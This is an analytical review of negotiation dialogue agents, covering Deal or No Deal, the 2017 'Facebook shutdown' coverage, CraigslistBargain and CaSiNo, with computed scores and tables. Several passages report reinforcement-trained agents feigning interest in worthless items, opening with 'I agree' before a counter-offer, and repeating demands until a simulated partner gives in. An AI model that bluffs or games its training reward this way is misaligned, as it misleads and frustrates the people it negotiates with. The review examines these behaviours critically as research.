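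In negotiations with people, reinforcement learning raised the agents' average score on agreed deals from 6.2 to 6.4, but lowered it from 4.7 to 4.3 when failed negotiations were counted. Lewis and colleagues' claim that these agents outperformed their imitation-trained counterparts therefore holds only for agreed deals. With failures counted, the agent that combined reinforcement learning with rollouts averaged 4.6, which was more than its human partners' 4.2 but no better than the imitation model's score. Only the agent with rollouts alone scored higher than the imitation model, with 5.2.

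Lewis also reports each agent's lead over its human partner, and each successive agent did better on this measure. The imitation model trailed people by 1.1 points, the reinforcement-trained agent by 0.7 and the agent with rollouts by 0.2, while the combined agent led by 0.4. But the combined agent led because its partners scored 1.6 points less than the imitation model's partners did. Its own score was no higher than the imitation model's. A lead over the partner is a reasonable measure in a contest where one side must lose, but in a game where both can gain, it rewards an agent for lowering the other side's score.

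Facebook wrote in its post that the best agent matched human negotiators, making better deals about as often as worse ones. It also wrote that people sometimes walk away, whereas the model "negotiates until it achieves a successful outcome". However, the agent that combined self-play training with simulated look-ahead reached no agreement in 43% of its conversations with people.

As the agents became more demanding, the frozen imitation model agreed more often, up from 87.9% to 94.4%, while people agreed less often. Lewis and colleagues observed that people often preferred zero points to giving in to an uncompromising opponent, which the model did not capture well. Training against a partner that gives in easily rewards agents for being demanding, a problem that researchers returned to between 2021 and 2023.

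People in the corpus sometimes threatened to leave. In one conversation from Lewis, a worker makes a final offer of four books, and the other demands an even split or no deal. They trade insults about walking away with nothing before one of them settles for a hat and a book. So the imitation model had examples of refusal to learn from, but it seldom held to a refusal in its own negotiations.

### Repeated demands and feigned interest

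Reinforcement learning changed the network's wording only slightly. Perplexity on the human test conversations rose about 7%, from 5.47 to 5.86, meaning the trained network predicted people's words slightly less well. In the test that ranked human messages by how likely the network was to send them, the person's real message came 518th on average, close to the imitation model's 522nd.

Planning with rollouts moved the agent much further from human choices. With planning, the person's real message ranked 844th on average, or 860th if the network had also had reinforcement learning. A random order would have placed it at about 1,042nd. The planner chose different sentences, but it took them from the unchanged imitation model, so they should have been about as fluent as before. Lewis and colleagues also note that a message people would rarely send may be bad English or may reflect a different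 decision about what to ask for.

The combined agent's conversations with people lasted 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model. In some of the extra turns, the agent only rephrased an earlier demand, which worked better on the imitation model than on people. In one failed negotiation from Lewis, the agent says "I will take the balls and hat" four times. The person offers it the hat and the book, explains that they need at least two balls and the book, asks whether it is reading their messages, and gives up.

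Persistence did sometimes help both sides. In another conversation, the agent and a person divided one book, one hat and three balls. The book was worth 6 points to the agent, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. For the person, the book was worth 3, the hat 1 and each ball 2. The agent offered the balls in exchange for the book and the hat. The person refused and asked for only the book, which would have given the person 3 points and the agent 4. The agent repeated its demand, and the person agreed after checking that they would get all the balls. The agent scored 10 and the person 6, the highest possible joint total. Lewis and colleagues present this conversation as an example of stubbornness, but the deal the agent insisted on also gave the person twice as many points as the person's own proposal. An imitation model that accepted that proposal would have left both worse off.

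The agent began its second message in that conversation with "Ok" before repeating its demand. The combined agent often opened with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. The researchers plausibly suggest that this habit came from the transcripts, where messages that start with "I agree" usually come near the end and the other person rarely continues to bargain. A simulated partner would therefore tend to accept whatever followed those words, so the agent learned to put them in front of its offers. Because people react differently from the simulated partner, some walkaways may have had as much to do with confusing messages as with greedy demands. These two causes can't be separated using the 2017 agents, because one network decided both what to offer and how to say it.

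The most widely quoted finding was that the agents learned to deceive. Lewis and colleagues found many cases where an agent showed interest in a worthless item and later "compromised" by giving it up. In their example, the two sides divide four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats have any value to the agent, at 5 points each. The agent first offers the person the ball and asks for everything else. When the person objects, the agent asks for just the hats, and the person accepts. The agent scores 10 and the person 6. The agent loses nothing by giving up the four books and the person gains 4 points, so the compromise produces the best available trade.

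The agents did ask for worthless items and then give them up, but the evidence doesn't show that this was a learned strategy. The paper doesn't count how often they did it, or compare them with the imitation model or with people. The imitation model had learned only a loose connection between values and requests, and "everything else" is a stock phrase in this game, so it may have asked for worthless books by mistake. An agent that makes this mistake and then gives way looks the same as one that bluffs. The project's accounts also differ on where the tactic came from. The paper says that people in the corpus were generally honest, while Facebook called feigned interest a tactic "that people use regularly". Counting requests for worthless items in the same scenarios before and after training would have shown whether training made them more common.

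This habit generally makes trades harder to find, because requests are the main clue to what the other side values. If an agent asks for books it doesn't want, a partner who believes the request may offer books even though the partner values hats less and the agent would prefer them.

### Drift from English and the shutdown story

The researchers froze the practice partner because in early runs, when both agents learned at once, their messages stopped resembling English. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reproduces one exchange that The Atlantic had published. One agent repeats that balls "have zero to me", followed by a long string of "to me", while the other answers with variations on "i can i i everything else" and rows of full stops.

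The reward in these runs depended only on the final score, so the agents weren't penalized for ungrammatical messages that led to points. With both networks changing, the listener could also adapt to whatever the speaker wrote. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), a study of agents that learn to communicate with people, describes how a speaker and a listener that learn together can settle on conventions that work only for that pair. A frozen partner can't adapt, so the agent has to keep using words that a model of human English responds to usefully. The imitation updates also discourage the agent from drifting away from human English.

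This technical detail made news worldwide at the end of July 2017. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, recalls the Telegraph's headline, "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) collected other examples, including an Australian television channel's reference to an "artificial intelligence emergency". Many reports implied that the researchers had acted out of fear.

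The researchers did stop the runs, but Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project had not been shut down. He said that some early experiments had rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal, not for good English, and that the team ended those experiments and added techniques to keep the language usable. A spokesperson quoted in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* said that the researchers had not set out to study the invented language. Dhruv Batra, another of the paper's authors, posted a similar reply on 31 July. According to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017), he complained that reporters had confused changing the parameters of an experiment with unplugging an AI.

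All these explanations come from Facebook or its researchers, who had an interest in reassuring the public, but the order of events supports their account. The company's post of 14 June mentioned the drift and the frozen partner that prevented it more than six weeks before the alarming headlines, and the paper describes both as routine matters of method. Facebook also published the code at the same time, which it would probably not have done if the results had frightened its researchers.

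Some of the corrections introduced errors of their own. The Register wrote that the team had found and fixed a software bug, and a Fast Co. Design report quoted by Snopes mentions a programming mistake. Lewis instead describes a program that behaved as its reward specified, with no reward for using English.

It is also doubtful that the drifted language was better for bargaining. Batra compared it to a shorthand in which saying a word five times might mean wanting five of an item, and Kahn calls it the most efficient way for one bot to negotiate with another. The paper reports no scores for these runs and no test of whether changing the number of repetitions changed the deal. In the published exchange, the first agent sends nearly the same message six times. A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic, as quoted by Language Log, only that such conversations sometimes still ended in agreement.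 The spokesperson also said that after other adjustments the agents' messages stayed readable but the agents bargained badly. Lewis includes a possible example, an argument in plain English in which each agent keeps telling the other to take two hats.

Keeping the words human therefore didn't ensure good bargaining, but it could limit how far training for reward moved an agent away from human behavior. The 2020 study got its best results with people when a language model trained on human text proposed the messages and the reward affected only the choice among them, much as the rollouts chose from a short list of candidates. The 2017 agent with the highest average score against people also left the trained network unchanged and only chose among its messages. When Liao and colleagues later used self-play on this game with a much larger language model, its dialogues became less varied, and they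 saw no sign that it had learned high-level negotiation tactics.

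## 2018: Choosing the offer separately from writing the sentence

The 2017 results left open whether greedy demands or confusing messages drove people away. Two papers published in 2018 separated choosing an offer from phrasing it. Yarats and Lewis trained one network to choose a type of message and another to put it into words. He He and colleagues, at Stanford, had a network choose from a short list of formal moves and took the wording from sentences that people had written. Both designs protected the language during reinforcement learning. But when the Stanford team rewarded its agents for their own score, most negotiations with people still failed, which suggests that the demands were the larger problem.

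### Why rewarding each word damages the language

The 2017 training method gives every word in a successful conversation a positive weight. If an agent writes "i need need the hat" and its partner gives in, training makes the second "need" more likely along with "hat", even though the repetition contributed nothing. These accidents should roughly cancel out over many conversations, because they also occur in failed ones. But the reward doesn't correct the wording if it drifts from normal English. The same parameters affect both the choice between "hat" and "books" and the network's grammar, so each adjustment to the bargaining can disturb the English a little.

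The practice partner is also a problem. It is a network trained only on sentences people wrote, and an odd string of words may make it agree. An agent that happens to find such a string is rewarded for using it again. Yarats and Lewis observed that agents could reach high scores in self-play this way, with sequences that no person could interpret.

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured the damage in a game where the right wording was known. One network translated French image captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first earned a reward when the second gave the correct German a high probability. The researchers scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. Training raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 and cut the English score from 27.2 to 12.4.

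The agents could write better English and still do well at the game. When Lee and colleagues added a reward for English to which a separate language model assigned high probability, the English score recovered to between 21.6 and 25.1, and the German score rose further, to about 27. But a fluent sentence can still carry the wrong meaning. In their illustration, an agent that wants to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" sends a remark about democracy. A negotiator could likewise learn to write good English that only its practice partner interprets as an offer.

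Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a formal account for language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They define drift as the average over prompts of

D(P ‖ π) = Σ P(m) ln [P(m) / π(m)]

where P(m) is the probability that a person would write the text m and π(m) is the model's probability for it. Like perplexity, this grows when the model gives little probability to what people write. They prove that if the reward depends only on the final answer, drift can grow without limit while the reward never falls. Imitation training has a fixed limit, because the training text itself lies at a fixed distance from human language.

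The proof concerns what training permits, and a particular model may drift very little. It also assumes that no one whose response affects the reward reads the reasoning. A negotiator's partner does read the messages, but this restrains the agent only to the extent that the partner reacts to their wording.

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, found that reinforcement learning severely damaged an agent's language on Deal or No Deal itself. Before reinforcement learning, their word-by-word agent used 109 different messages across 200 test scenarios. Afterwards it used five, even though the researchers made one imitation update after every four reward updates. Its perplexity rose from 5.2 to 8.2. Its average score, apparently with failures counted as zero, rose from 3.75 to 7.61 because it had learned to keep demanding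 the hat and the ball until the simulated partner gave in.

Agents that wrote poorly sometimes still reached good deals. In one sample conversation, the hat is worth 7 points to the agent and the ball 3. Its partner values the hat at 6 and each of four books at 1. The agent sends "I need the hat and ball" three times, the partner gives in, and they score 10 and 4. No other division has a higher joint total, because the agent demands only items it values more than its partner does.

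### Learning fifty types of message

Yarats and Lewis wanted to group messages by their effect on the negotiation, regardless of their wording. With two books, one hat and two balls available, a person can ask for the hat and one book, or offer the partner one book and both balls. The two sentences share few words but propose the same division. The researchers built their agent in four steps:

1. They trained a classifier to predict the final division from a conversation. When given an unfinished conversation, the classifier estimates the deal that would follow if the two sides stopped there.
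2. They trained a network to assign each human message one of 50 codes. The network had to predict the next message and the classifier's estimate from the codes alone, without seeing the earlier words. For each message, the program tried all 50 codes, kept the one that fitted best, and adjusted the network towards it.
3. They trained a writer to reproduce each human message from its code and the conversation so far. The writer didn't see the item values, so it depended heavily on the code to know what to ask for.
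4. They trained a chooser to predict the next code from the conversation, the available items and the agent's values for them.

The program learned a separate set of 50 codes for each set of possible agreements, so the same code could stand for different proposals when there were two books and when there were four. In use, the chooser picks a code and the writer turns it into a sentence. The probability of a message x is

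p(x | v, h) = Σ_z p(x | z, h) · p(z | v, h)

where h is the conversation so far, v stands for the items and the agent's values, and z runs over the 50 codes. The writer supplies the first factor and the chooser the second. During reinforcement learning, Yarats and Lewis froze everything except the chooser. The reward could therefore make the agent demand the hat more often, but it couldn't change how the writer expressed that demand.

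The codes also improved planning. The 2017 planner's candidate messages could all be different wordings of the same demand. The new planner took the most probable distinct codes, wrote one message for each, and ran the simulations on those messages.

Zhao and colleagues later extended the idea. Their agent made 10 hidden choices, each from 20 options, and they applied the reward only to those choices, with no imitation updates. Its average score rose from 2.65 to 7.27, nearly as high as the word-by-word agent's, while its perplexity rose only from 5.4 to 6.1. It also used more distinct messages, up from 58 to 202.

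### Scores and language with the learned types

The full model's advantage depended on codes that captured what a message would lead to, not just on splitting the two jobs. Yarats and Lewis also built a version without the separate stage for learning the codes, and one of its codes covered both a request for the books and the hat and an offer to give the hat away. This version averaged 4.68 points against a word-by-word network, fewer than a copy of that network scored against the same opponent.

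Planning raised the scores further. The researchers tested each kind of planning against two opponents, and the 95% margins are within 0.19 points.

| Agent's planning | Score against an opponent without rollouts | Score against an opponent with ordinary rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.08 | 4.91 |
| Ordinary rollouts | 7.81 | 6.57 |
| Diverse rollouts (one message per code) | 8.41 | 7.36 |

These are again only the agent's own scores, without joint points or Pareto rates, so they can't show that either kind of planning led to more cross-issue trades.

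The table allows a rough estimate of joint points when both sides have the same label. If both ran the same model, as the labels suggest, they should have scored the same on average, so their joint points would be about 10.2 when neither planned and 13.1 when both used ordinary rollouts. Two planners thus seem to have earned more points between them than two agents that didn't plan. But if failed negotiations count as zero, more frequent agreement could explain the whole difference, provided that the agents without planning failed to agree in more than about a fifth of their negotiations. The paper doesn't give agreement rates.

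In one sample conversation, two agents nearly miss a good trade while dividing one book, one hat and four balls. The agent with diverse rollouts values the book at 9, the hat at 1 and the balls at nothing. The other values the hat at 6, each ball at 1 and the book at nothing. The first agent asks for the book and the hat, and truthfully says that the balls are worthless to it. When the other insists on the hat, the first replies "Then no deal," risking the 9 points it would get from the book for a hat worth 1. It gives way only after another message, and they finish with 9 and 10 points, the highest possible joint total.

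Yarats and Lewis also ran 1,415 dialogues on Mechanical Turk, in which people negotiated with one of six agents or with another person, then rated their partner's language from 1 to 5.

| Partner | Partner's average score | Language rating | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 6.64 | 3.85 | 6.36 |
| Learned types, imitation only | 5.42 | 3.68 | 3.07 |
| Word-by-word, imitation only | 5.30 | 3.56 | 3.96 |
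| Learned types, reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 3.60 | 6.52 |
| Word-by-word, reinforcement learning | 6.01 | 3.52 | 3.99 |
| Learned types, rollouts | 7.45 | 3.55 | 4.89 |
| Word-by-word, rollouts | 6.99 | 3.43 | 4.38 |

Both agents with rollouts scored higher than people did, but the paper doesn't state whether the averages include failed negotiations. They probably don't, because the word-by-word planner's 6.99 is close to the 7.1 that the equivalent 2017 agent averaged on agreed deals. That agent averaged only 5.2 with failures counted as zero. If many people also walked away from the new agents without a deal, the agents may have had little or no advantage over people once failures are counted.

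In each pair, the agent with learned types was rated slightly higher for language than the word-by-word agent. After reinforcement learning, the ratings fell by 0.08 points for the agent with learned types and by 0.04 for the word-by-word agent, so there is little sign that the split protected the language. These differences are too small to interpret, with about 200 dialogues per system and no published margins of error.

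The computer tests provide better evidence. Yarats and Lewis plotted score against perplexity during training, and the agent that changed only its choice of type scored higher at the same perplexity than agents that changed everything. The first agent repeated a message in 1% of its dialogues, compared with 12% for a word-by-word agent trained with the 2017 mix of reward and imitation updates.

Even without reinforcement learning, 60% of the distinct messages from the agent with learned types were new, but this freedom led it to contradict itself within a message 23 times and its opponent 11 times in 1,000 dialogues. Some agents also still confusingly opened with "Okay deal" before making a different offer. The researchers found this only in agents that used rollouts, so it seems to have come from planning against a simulated partner and not from damage to the language.

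### Formal moves and borrowed sentences

He and colleagues divided the work in a way that a person can inspect. Their agent represents each message as a dialogue act, a short formal label for what the message does, such as propose(book=1, hat=2). Three components handle the acts:

1. A parser converts the partner's message into an act with hand-written rules. It looks for keywords, items and numbers, and uses words like "I" and "you" to work out who would get what.
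2. A manager reads the acts so far and chooses the next one. It is a small neural network that first learned to imitate the order of acts in human conversations. Its vocabulary contains fewer than 10 kinds of act, plus the quantities that go with them.
3. A generator searches a store of human messages for replies that performed the same kind of act in a similar context. It chooses one of the best matches and fills in the new quantities.

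Reinforcement learning changes only the manager. The agent can still repeat itself or reply with something irrelevant, but it can't invent ungrammatical strings, because people wrote its sentences.

The acts leave out information that matters for trading. On Deal or No Deal, the parser recognises greetings, questions, agreement, disagreement, proposals and insistence on an earlier proposal, but it has no act for stating a preference. It treats the word "nothing" as a sign of disagreement, so it would probably classify "the balls are worth nothing to me" as disagreement. The generator has access to the sentence, but the manager, which chooses the offer, does not, so the manager has to infer what the partner wants from the partner's proposals.

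A hybrid version by He and colleagues partly compensated for this by combining learned acts with rules for filling in the quantities. This version keeps an estimate of the partner's values. When the two sides disagree, it gives up the item for which its own value minus the partner's is lowest, and takes an item it estimates to be worthless to the partner. In the earlier example, a book is worth 1 to the agent and 2 to the person, a hat 2 and 1, and the ball 1 to both. The differences are −1, +1 and 0, so an agent with accurate estimates gives up a book first. The researchers had written a cross-issue trade into the program, so it didn't need to learn one from the transcripts or the reward.

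### Three rewards and their results with people

The researchers trained word-by-word agents and agents that used acts, with three rewards. The first was the agent's own score, which they call utility. The second, fairness, increased as the difference between the two sides' scores shrank. The third was the number of messages in the conversation. Any negotiation that ended without agreement earned −1. Each agent practised for 5,000 conversations against a frozen imitation model.

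None of these rewards measures joint points. In the books-and-hats example, the near-even split gives the two sides 5 and 6 points, and the better trade gives them 6 and 7. The difference is 1 in both cases, so the fairness reward is the same for both deals.

Workers on Mechanical Turk then negotiated with each agent and rated from 1 to 5 how much it behaved like a reasonable person. He et al. don't state how they scored Deal or No Deal negotiations that ended without a deal, but they must have counted them as zero. Otherwise the agent that scored 2.9 against people's 1.8 would have averaged 4.7 joint points per agreed deal, less than half of what a random division yields. The two columns of joint points below are calculated from their results.

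| System | Agreed | Agent's and person's points, failures as zero | Joint points, failures as zero | Joint points per agreed deal | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 78% | 5.5 and 5.3 | 10.8 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| Imitation, words | 70% | 4.7 and 5.0 | 9.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Imitation, acts | 67% | 5.2 and 5.0 | 10.2 | 15.2 | 3.2 |
| Acts with trading rules | 72% | 5.2 and 5.2 | 10.4 | 14.4 | 4.2 |
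| Own score, words | 33% | 2.9 and 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.2 | 1.7 |
| Own score, acts | 38% | 3.3 and 2.3 | 5.6 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
| Fairness, words | 79% | 5.7 and 5.9 | 11.6 | 14.7 | 3.2 |
| Fairness, acts | 77% | 4.2 and 5.4 | 9.6 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Length, words | 48% | 3.4 and 2.9 | 6.3 | 13.1 | 1.6 |
| Length, acts | 54% | 2.5 and 3.1 | 5.6 | 10.4 | 2.5 |

Among the agents trained only by imitation, the one that used acts scored half a point more than the word-by-word agent, while human partners scored the same with both. Two published conversations about the same two books, one hat and two balls show how such a gap can arise. Each book is worth 4 to the agent and 3 to the person, the hat is worth 2 to the agent and nothing to the person, and each ball is worth nothing to the agent and 2 to the person.

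In the conversation described earlier, the word-by-word agent says "ok" to one book and one ball, so it scores 4 and its human partner scores 5. Each ends up with an item that is worthless to them but worth 2 points to the other, and swapping the hat for the ball would have given them 6 and 7. The human contributed to the missed swap by asking for the hat despite having no use for it. When the agent that uses acts insists on both books and the hat, they score 10 and 4, the highest joint total possible.

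Rewarding the agents for their own score lowered their scores when they negotiated with people. The word-by-word agent's score fell from 4.7 to 2.9 and the act-based agent's from 5.2 to 3.3, because most people refused to agree. He et al. found that the act-based agent had learned to insist on its offer. Its practice partner usually gave in after a few turns, but people became annoyed.

This comparison helps answer the question left open in 2017. The act-based agent used sentences that people had written, yet its agreement rate was only 5 percentage points higher than the word-by-word agent's. Both rates were about 30 points or more below those of the corresponding imitation models. Bad wording therefore can't account for most of the walkaways, though it may have contributed. An agent that keeps sending well-formed refusals also seems inhuman, and this one was rated only 2.8.

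He and colleagues left the imitation updates out of their reinforcement learning to keep the comparison fair. The 2017 agent that had those updates, but no rollouts, still reached agreement with 67% of people. The updates may therefore have restrained its demands as well as its wording, although other differences in training could also explain the gap. Leaving them out also meant that the word-by-word agents in this study lacked a protection that earlier researchers had considered necessary, so the study exaggerates how much acts improve the language.

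A word-by-word agent trained with the fairness reward produced the best joint result. It and its human partners averaged 11.6 joint points, compared with 9.7 for the imitation model and 10.8 for two people. Most of the gain over imitation came from more frequent agreement. The agent's conversations were the shortest, at four turns, because people accepted most of its offers immediately. The researchers don't report margins of error for these scores, so its lead over two people may be due to chance. Its lead over the agent rewarded for its own score, which averaged 4.7, is much larger. The two agents had the same design and learned from the same transcripts, so the reward must explain most of that difference.

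Training for fairness did not help the act-based agent in the same way. It scored 1.2 points less than its human partners, so it also did poorly on the fairness objective itself. He et al. observed that it tended to wait for the other side's offer and sometimes changed its own afterwards.

The agents with explicit trading rules were rated the most human-like of any program, at 4.2, but their 10.4 joint points were barely above the act-based imitation model's 10.2. They may have estimated people's values poorly, since they had only a few offers to infer them from. They may also have ended some negotiations early, because they accepted any proposal that improved on the previous one, even if a better trade remained.

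Rewarding longer conversations taught the act-based agent to ask questions and delay its offers. Questions could in principle reveal what the other side values, but the parser gave the agent's manager no way to use an answer about preferences. The agent's agreed deals averaged only 10.4 joint points, about what a random division would give.

### CraigslistBargain and the missing value of free delivery

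He and colleagues also wanted to study richer language than people use to divide books and hats. They collected CraigslistBargain, 6,682 dialogues in which workers played the buyer and seller of an item. The scenarios came from 1,402 real postings on the classified-advertising site Craigslist, for things such as furniture, phones and cars. Both sides saw the description and the listing price, and the buyer also received a private target price of 50%, 70% or 90% of the listing price.

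The workers wrote about 15 words per turn, twice as many as in Deal or No Deal. The researchers encouraged them to embellish the description and to negotiate side offers. In one dialogue, a television is listed at $275 and the buyer's target is $192. The buyer proposes $150. The seller asks for $245 but offers free delivery if the buyer lives nearby, and they settle on $225 with delivery.

The score ignores the delivery. It places zero at the midpoint m between the listing price L and the buyer's target B, and for a final price p gives

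seller's score = (p − m) / (L − m)

buyer's score = (m − p) / (m − B)

Since m is halfway between L and B, the two denominators are equal and the scores always add up to zero. For the television, m is $233.50, so the agreed price gives the buyer about 0.20 and the seller about −0.20. No agreed price can raise the joint score, so the scored task is purely distributive.

The negotiation can still include a trade across issues. Suppose delivery costs the seller $5 in time and fuel but is worth $25 to the buyer. If they change a deal from $210 with collection to $225 with delivery, each is $10 better off. Under the score, however, the buyer loses 0.36 and the seller gains the same amount. An agent trained on this reward is not rewarded for finding a side offer that helps both sides, unless mentioning one moves the price or secures agreement.

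When the researchers rewarded the word-by-word agent for its own score on this task, it almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. Offering to pick up the item sounds like a concession, but the agent did it whether or not the seller cared about delivery. Three sentences made up 81.6% of its messages. It reached agreement with 31% of people, always or nearly always at its target price.

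*A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) calculates the scores differently. It measures each side's gain from the worst price that side would accept, which it sets at 70% of the listing price for the seller and the full listing price for the buyer. If the listing price is L and the agreed price is p, the seller gains p − 0.7L and the buyer gains L − p. These gains add up to 0.3L, or $82.50 for the television, whatever the agreed price. Both sides can therefore benefit from a deal, but they still can't increase the total by trading one issue for another.

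*Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (2022) accordingly lists CraigslistBargain as distributive and Deal or No Deal as integrative. *INA* (2023) introduced a separate dataset to train agents for sales that involve more than price. Its buyers and sellers also negotiate delivery and can add or remove products from a bundle, such as a chair and its cushion.

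## 2021: How people trade in the CaSiNo campsite dialogues

Chawla and colleagues designed CaSiNo to combine a score that rewards trades, as in Deal or No Deal, with a subject people can talk about, as in CraigslistBargain. Its 1,030 dialogues suggest that people find better deals when their priorities make such deals possible, although the paper doesn't report how many trades they missed. Later models trained on these dialogues infer a partner's priorities fairly well, but there is much less evidence on how well they bargain.

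### A camping trip with a lesson first

The 846 participants, all workers on Mechanical Turk, played neighbours at a campsite. Everyone already had basic supplies, and each pair divided nine extra packages: three of food, three of water and three of firewood. The researchers randomly assigned each person an order of priority for the three items. Each package of the top item was worth 5 points, the middle item 4 and the lowest 3, so all nine packages were worth 36 points to either person. Participants also wrote down a reason for each priority from their own experience. One recalled running out of water on a strenuous hike.

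Before negotiating, participants watched a video about two art collectors making a deal. It encouraged them to open with high offers, discuss preferences, express emotion appropriately and argue from their own requirements. Chawla and colleagues added the video because research shows that the average person negotiates badly, which could make the transcripts, and any system trained on them, worse. They saw reinforcement learning as another possible remedy, but considered it difficult and prone to producing degenerate behaviour.

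CaSiNo was therefore an early attempt to act on the idea that models learn their faults from people. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* describes supervised learning as mimicking average human behaviour, and the coaching video was meant to improve that behaviour. We can't tell whether it did, because there was no uncoached group to compare against. Only the advice to discuss preferences directly encourages trades, while high opening offers mainly help people claim more. The written instructions also told participants to "Try hard to get as many items as you can!", although their scores depended on which items they got, not just how many.

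The pay gave people more reason to trade than in Deal or No Deal. Workers received $2 for about 20 minutes, plus 8.33 cents for every point. If either person walked away, both were paid for 5 points. Someone walked away in 36 dialogues (3.5%), whereas about a fifth of the pairs in Deal or No Deal failed to agree. The researchers required at least 10 messages per conversation and later removed dialogues in which people made little effort. The remaining dialogues average 11.6 messages, with about 22 words and punctuation marks per message, and are several times as long as those in Deal or No Deal.

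### What a missed trade costs

A pair reaches its highest joint total when each item goes to whoever values it more. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two people's values for a package of item i, that total is

J_max = 3 · Σᵢ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

If one person ranks food first, water second and firewood third, the best total the two can reach depends on which of the six possible orders the other person has.

| The other person's order | Best joint total | Number of such orders |
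|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 × (5 + 4 + 3) = 36 | 1 |
| One neighbouring pair swapped, such as food, firewood, water | 3 × (5 + 4 + 4) = 39 | 2 |
| Any other, such as firewood, water, food | 3 × (5 + 4 + 5) = 42 | 3 |

If all six priority orders are equally likely, a sixth of the pairs have nothing to gain by trading, half can reach a combined 42 points, and the best possible total averages 40. A pair that divided the packages without regard to anyone's priorities would average 36, which is 10% below the best possible total, compared with about a third below in Deal or No Deal.

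An agent can therefore earn 90% of the maximum joint points in CaSiNo without learning to trade. The share of the available gain above 36 points that a pair captures is a more informative measure. Walkaways can also affect joint points much more than trading does. A failed negotiation leaves the pair with 10 joint points, 26 fewer than a deal that ignores priorities, while missing the largest possible trade loses them 6. At 8.33 cents a point, those 6 points were worth 50 cents to the two workers together.

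### How one pair reached 41 points

In the paper's sample dialogue, two participants work out a trade over several messages. One, who says their group goes on runs, values water at 5, food at 4 and firewood at 3. The partner values food at 5, firewood at 4 and water at 3. If every item went to the person who valued it more, the runner would get only the water, worth 15 points, and the partner would get the food and firewood, worth 27.

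The runner first asks about preferences. The partner mentions firewood, because their group likes bigger fires. The runner says they don't care much for fires and would rather have extra water. Water is the partner's lowest priority, but the partner calls it "a little important" and suggests splitting it or getting more food instead. The partner offers all the water for all the food. The runner refuses, saying food is essential to the group's morale, and asks for one package. Finally, the partner recalls the remark about fires and proposes to take all the firewood in return for the water, leaving the runner one food package.

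They agree that the runner gets three water and one food, worth 3 × 5 + 4 = 19 points, and the partner gets three firewood and two food, worth 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22. Their joint total is 41 out of a possible 42, which captures five-sixths of the available gain above 36. They miss the last point because the runner insisted on keeping a food package that was worth 4 to the runner and 5 to the partner. The deal is still Pareto-optimal, because the only division with a higher total would reduce the runner's score to 15, a much less even result.

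A fairly even split could have given the runner two water, one food and one firewood, for 17 points, and the partner the rest, for 21. Swapping the runner's firewood for the partner's only package of water gives the deal they reached, which is worth 2 more points to the runner and 1 more to the partner. This swap depended on a remark about fires that the runner had made several messages earlier. An imitation model would have to learn that such a remark matters later, even though the next few messages are about water and food.

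### More room for trade, more joint points

Chawla and colleagues graded every scenario 1, 2 or 3 according to whether the most points the pair could earn together was 36, 39 or 42. The grade correlated with the joint points the pairs actually earned at r = 0.425. The correlation would have been 1 if every pair had reached its maximum, and close to zero if people had ignored priorities when dividing the packages, since their totals would then have averaged 36 at every grade. So the people in CaSiNo weren't simply haggling over a fixed total, whatever they assumed at the start about the other side's wishes.

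The correlation doesn't show how many trades participants found. The paper doesn't report the average joint total at each grade or the share of deals that were Pareto-optimal, which was 76.9% for people in Deal or No Deal. Walkaways could also have contributed to the correlation if they were more common among pairs who wanted the same things. And two people with different top priorities may each ask for their favourite item and get it, which raises the total without either working out what the other wants.

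Partners' scores were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.092). This is partly because both people scored 5 in the 36 pairs who walked away, far below the others, and that small cluster pulls the correlation upwards. The figure is therefore only limited further evidence of trading, even though the two scores would move in exactly opposite directions in a game with a fixed total.

### Which messages went with better deals

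Three annotators labeled the 4,615 messages in 396 of the dialogues, using nine negotiation strategies. A message could have several labels. Two labels are especially relevant to finding a trade. "No-Need" means that someone says they can do without an item, and "Elicit-Pref" means that someone asks what the other person wants. The table shows how these two labels and the labels for arguing correlate with joint points. An asterisk marks correlations that are significant at the 1% level.

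| Label | What the person does | Messages | Correlation with joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-Need | Says they don't need an item | 196 | −0.003 |
| Elicit-Pref | Asks about the partner's preferences | 377 | 0.053 |
| Self-Need | Argues from their own need | 964 | −0.003 |
| Other-Need | Argues from the needs of others, such as children | 409 | −0.176* |
| Vouch-Fairness | Appeals to fairness for their own benefit | 439 | −0.140* |

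People argued from their own needs about five times as often as they gave up an item. There were only 196 No-Need messages in 396 dialogues, so at least half the dialogues had none. Participants asked about the other side's preferences in only 8% of messages, even after a video that encouraged them to discuss preferences. These counts make the conversations look more like pleading than trading, though a plea can also reveal the speaker's priorities. For example, someone who says they sweat a lot and need water has done so if the claim reflects how much they value water.

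Neither No-Need nor Elicit-Pref had a clear relationship with joint points. A small benefit is still possible, and asking about preferences may help only if someone uses the answer. The paper concludes that cooperative strategies were associated with more favourable outcomes, but for the strategies it tested, this holds for satisfaction and liking for the partner, not for joint points. Small talk, for example, correlated at 0.127 with the partner's liking for the speaker and at −0.022 with joint points.

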